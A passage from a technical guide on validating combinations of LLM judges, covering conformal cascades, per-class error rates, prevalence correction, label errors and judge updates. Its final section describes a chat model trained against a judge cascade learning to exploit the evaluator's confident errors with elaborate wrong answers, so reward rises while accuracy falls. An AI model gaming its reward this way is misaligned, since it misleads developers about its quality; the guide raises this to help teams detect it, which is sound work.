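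The proof also requires the labelled sample and the later items to come from the same distribution. To test a mild violation of this requirement, Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on replies from some chat models and applied them to replies from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of splits and gave slightly fewer verdicts. Jung and colleagues used only LLM judges, but the method can use any judge that returns a confidence, including a trained evaluator.

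#### Choosing among more than two replies

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this method breaks down when the judge must pick the best of many replies. The judge's probability is spread over more options, and higher confidence no longer reliably means better agreement with people. They measured agreement at 20 confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter of two thresholds had lower agreement. For Qwen2.5 72B on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of pairs with five candidate summaries and 34% with twenty. Random ordering would give about 50%.

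The repair has two stages. The first makes a shortlist by *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to decide how many options to keep. For each labelled item, it records the judge's rank for the reply people preferred. If that reply was in the judge's top three on about 90% of items, the shortlist for a new item is the judge's top three. The exact cutoff is the ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the n recorded ranks. The second stage measures the judge's margin between its favourite and the next-best reply on the shortlist, and sets a threshold for this margin using the same exact bound as before. If each stage has a 10% error limit, the combined target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement.

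With ten candidates, Qwen2.5 72B met this target on TL;DR in 95.8% of random splits and gave a verdict on 64% of items. A single threshold on the same kind of margin met the target in 72.6% of splits and gave a verdict on 50% of items. Five cascades of two or three judges met the target in 63% to 69% of splits with single thresholds and in more than 91% with both stages.

The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist omits the right reply less often as the margin grows. Li, Zhou and colleagues checked this on their data, but it isn't mathematically guaranteed. The size of the single-threshold failures is also surprising. A fixed sequence should preserve the guarantee whatever the order of the thresholds, so a poor ranking should reduce the number of verdicts without lowering the agreement rate. The experimental set-up may have contributed to the failures. For yes/no questions and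 pairs, the simpler method is enough.

### Results for each class

An overall limit on lost accuracy can hide a serious failure when one class is rare. If 5% of items are positive, a two-point loss in accuracy could consist entirely of missed positives, or 40% of all positives. A team should therefore measure the true positive and true negative rates separately and set a limit for each.

When positives are rare, measuring a combination rule's true positive rate precisely takes a large random sample. At 5% prevalence, a random sample of 200 items contains about 10 positives and 190 negatives. If the rule finds 8 of the 10 positives, its true positive rate is 80%, but the 95% interval (by Wilson's method) runs from 49% to 94%. If it correctly labels 186 of the 190 negatives, the interval for the true negative rate is much narrower, from 95% to 99%. If the rule found 80 of 100 positives, the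 interval for the true positive rate would run from 71% to 87%, but a random sample would need about 2,000 labeled items to contain that many positives.

Labelling extra items that either judge flagged finds positives faster. But the sample then contains too few of the positives that both judges missed, which makes the rule look more sensitive than it is. To correct for this, the team has to label some unflagged items too and weight each group by its share of real traffic.

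### Correcting a reported rate

Teams often care less about individual verdicts than about a total, such as the share of replies that are harmful. To correct a rule's raw count, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which solves the earlier equation for the reported share:

true share = (reported share + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1).

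For the example judges, the rule that both must agree has a true positive rate of 63% and a true negative rate of 99%. If the rule labels 13.4% of items positive, the corrected share of positives is (0.134 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.63 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.124/0.62 = 20%. The two rates should come from testing the whole rule on labelled items, because calculating them from each judge's separate rates assumes that the judges' errors are independent.

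Uncertainty in the two rates carries over to the result. With θ for the corrected share, p for the reported share among N unlabelled items, q₁ and q₀ for the true positive and true negative rates, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled positives and negatives, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)².

Suppose N is very large and the team has 100 random labels, 20 of them positive. The 95% interval then extends about 7.4 points either side of 20%. Counting positives among the 100 labelled items, without using the judges, would give an interval of 7.8 points either side, so the judges barely narrow it. With 50 labels from each class, the corrected interval shrinks to 5.6 points either side. The paper recommends dividing labels between the classes according to the judge's error rates, which a small pilot sample can estimate.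 This is practical only if the team has a supply of known positives as difficult as those in its traffic.

The correction beats direct counting only if the judge is good enough. For a judge equally accurate on both classes, the paper's condition requires accuracy above about 85%. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only if the true share lies between 17% and 83%. None of the seven LLM judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on the easier AlpacaEval.

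#### When prevalence changes

The correction still works after prevalence changes, provided that the rule's two rates stay the same. If the share of positives falls from 20% to 2%, the both-must-agree rule gives a "yes" verdict in 2.24% of cases, and the formula corrects this to 2%. A correction based on the old predictive values would still count 94% of "yes" verdicts and 8.5% of "no" verdicts as positives, giving 10.5%.

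When prevalence is low, however, the estimate depends heavily on the true negative rate. If that rate is really 98% and the team uses 99%, the estimate will be 1.6 points too high, an error nearly as large as the true share in this example. The team should also recalculate which fusion rule is best, since that depends on prevalence.

### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels can make a good rule fail its test or a bad one pass. Rechecking the items where the rule contradicts the label will catch some wrong labels, as it did on HaluEval. But if the team rechecks only those items, every correction raises the rule's measured accuracy, because items where the rule and the label are both wrong are never rechecked. The team should also recheck a random sample of the items where the rule and the label agree. The 20 undisputed items in Li and colleagues' review guard against a reviewer who assumes every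 item is a mistake, but they are too few to estimate how many errors remain.

The way a team combines its raters' grades can change the validation result. On ELLIPSE, 46.8% of the averaged human grades fell exactly halfway between two levels. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up, which made Perplexity's Decider look too strict by 0.46 levels on average. Rounding them down would have made its average bias almost zero. The team should decide how to combine and round grades before it sees any verdicts.

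### Updates to a judge

Changing the version of either judge changes the combination rule, even if the threshold stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared successive versions of LLM judges on fixed sets of answers. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable improvement, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next one up. None of the MiniMax releases reliably improved on its predecessor. On one benchmark, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 77.9% accurate, while the 32-billion-parameter model was 76.9% accurate.

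The team can reuse its labels by running the new judge on the same items. The comparison should be paired, counting only the items that exactly one version of the rule gets right. Suppose the new version corrects 12 errors and introduces 5. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 14% of the time (McNemar's exact test), so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Each time the team uses the results to adjust the rule, it tunes the rule to the test items, so it will eventually need new ones.

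Verdicts can also change without an announced update. Across five runs of Jev on RiceChem, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 items. The team should therefore save each judge's raw output, model version and prompt, and record how the team's software handles unreadable replies. In one experiment in the audit of judge updates, the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A without recording that it had done so, so the researchers could not tell how much of a large change in accuracy came from the judges.

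The share of items a cascade passes on to the second judge can also warn of problems without new labels. If that share moves well away from its value in the labelled sample, either the items or the first judge has changed. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the first judge can make more errors without becoming less confident.

### Rules that supply a training reward

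Validation is least reliable when developers train a model on the rule's verdicts. Training makes the outputs that the rule rewards more common, including bad outputs that it wrongly accepts. Later outputs then come from a different distribution than the labelled sample, which breaks the assumption behind every bound above.

A cascade may be especially vulnerable when a chat model is trained against it, because outputs on which the trained evaluator is confidently wrong never reach the LLM judge. If the chat model learns to produce such outputs, the rule's measured reward will rise and its costs will fall while its accuracy gets worse. The chat model could plausibly do this by writing elaborate wrong answers, since Jev makes more confident errors on them. Jung and colleagues' test with replies from unfamiliar models is reassuring about ordinary changes of source, but those models had not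 been trained to satisfy the cascade.

A team that uses a rule this way should periodically label fresh outputs during training and remeasure both error rates. It should also send the LLM judge a random sample of the outputs that the trained evaluator confidently kept. People should check some of these outputs too, because the evaluator and the LLM judge may share the error that training exploits.
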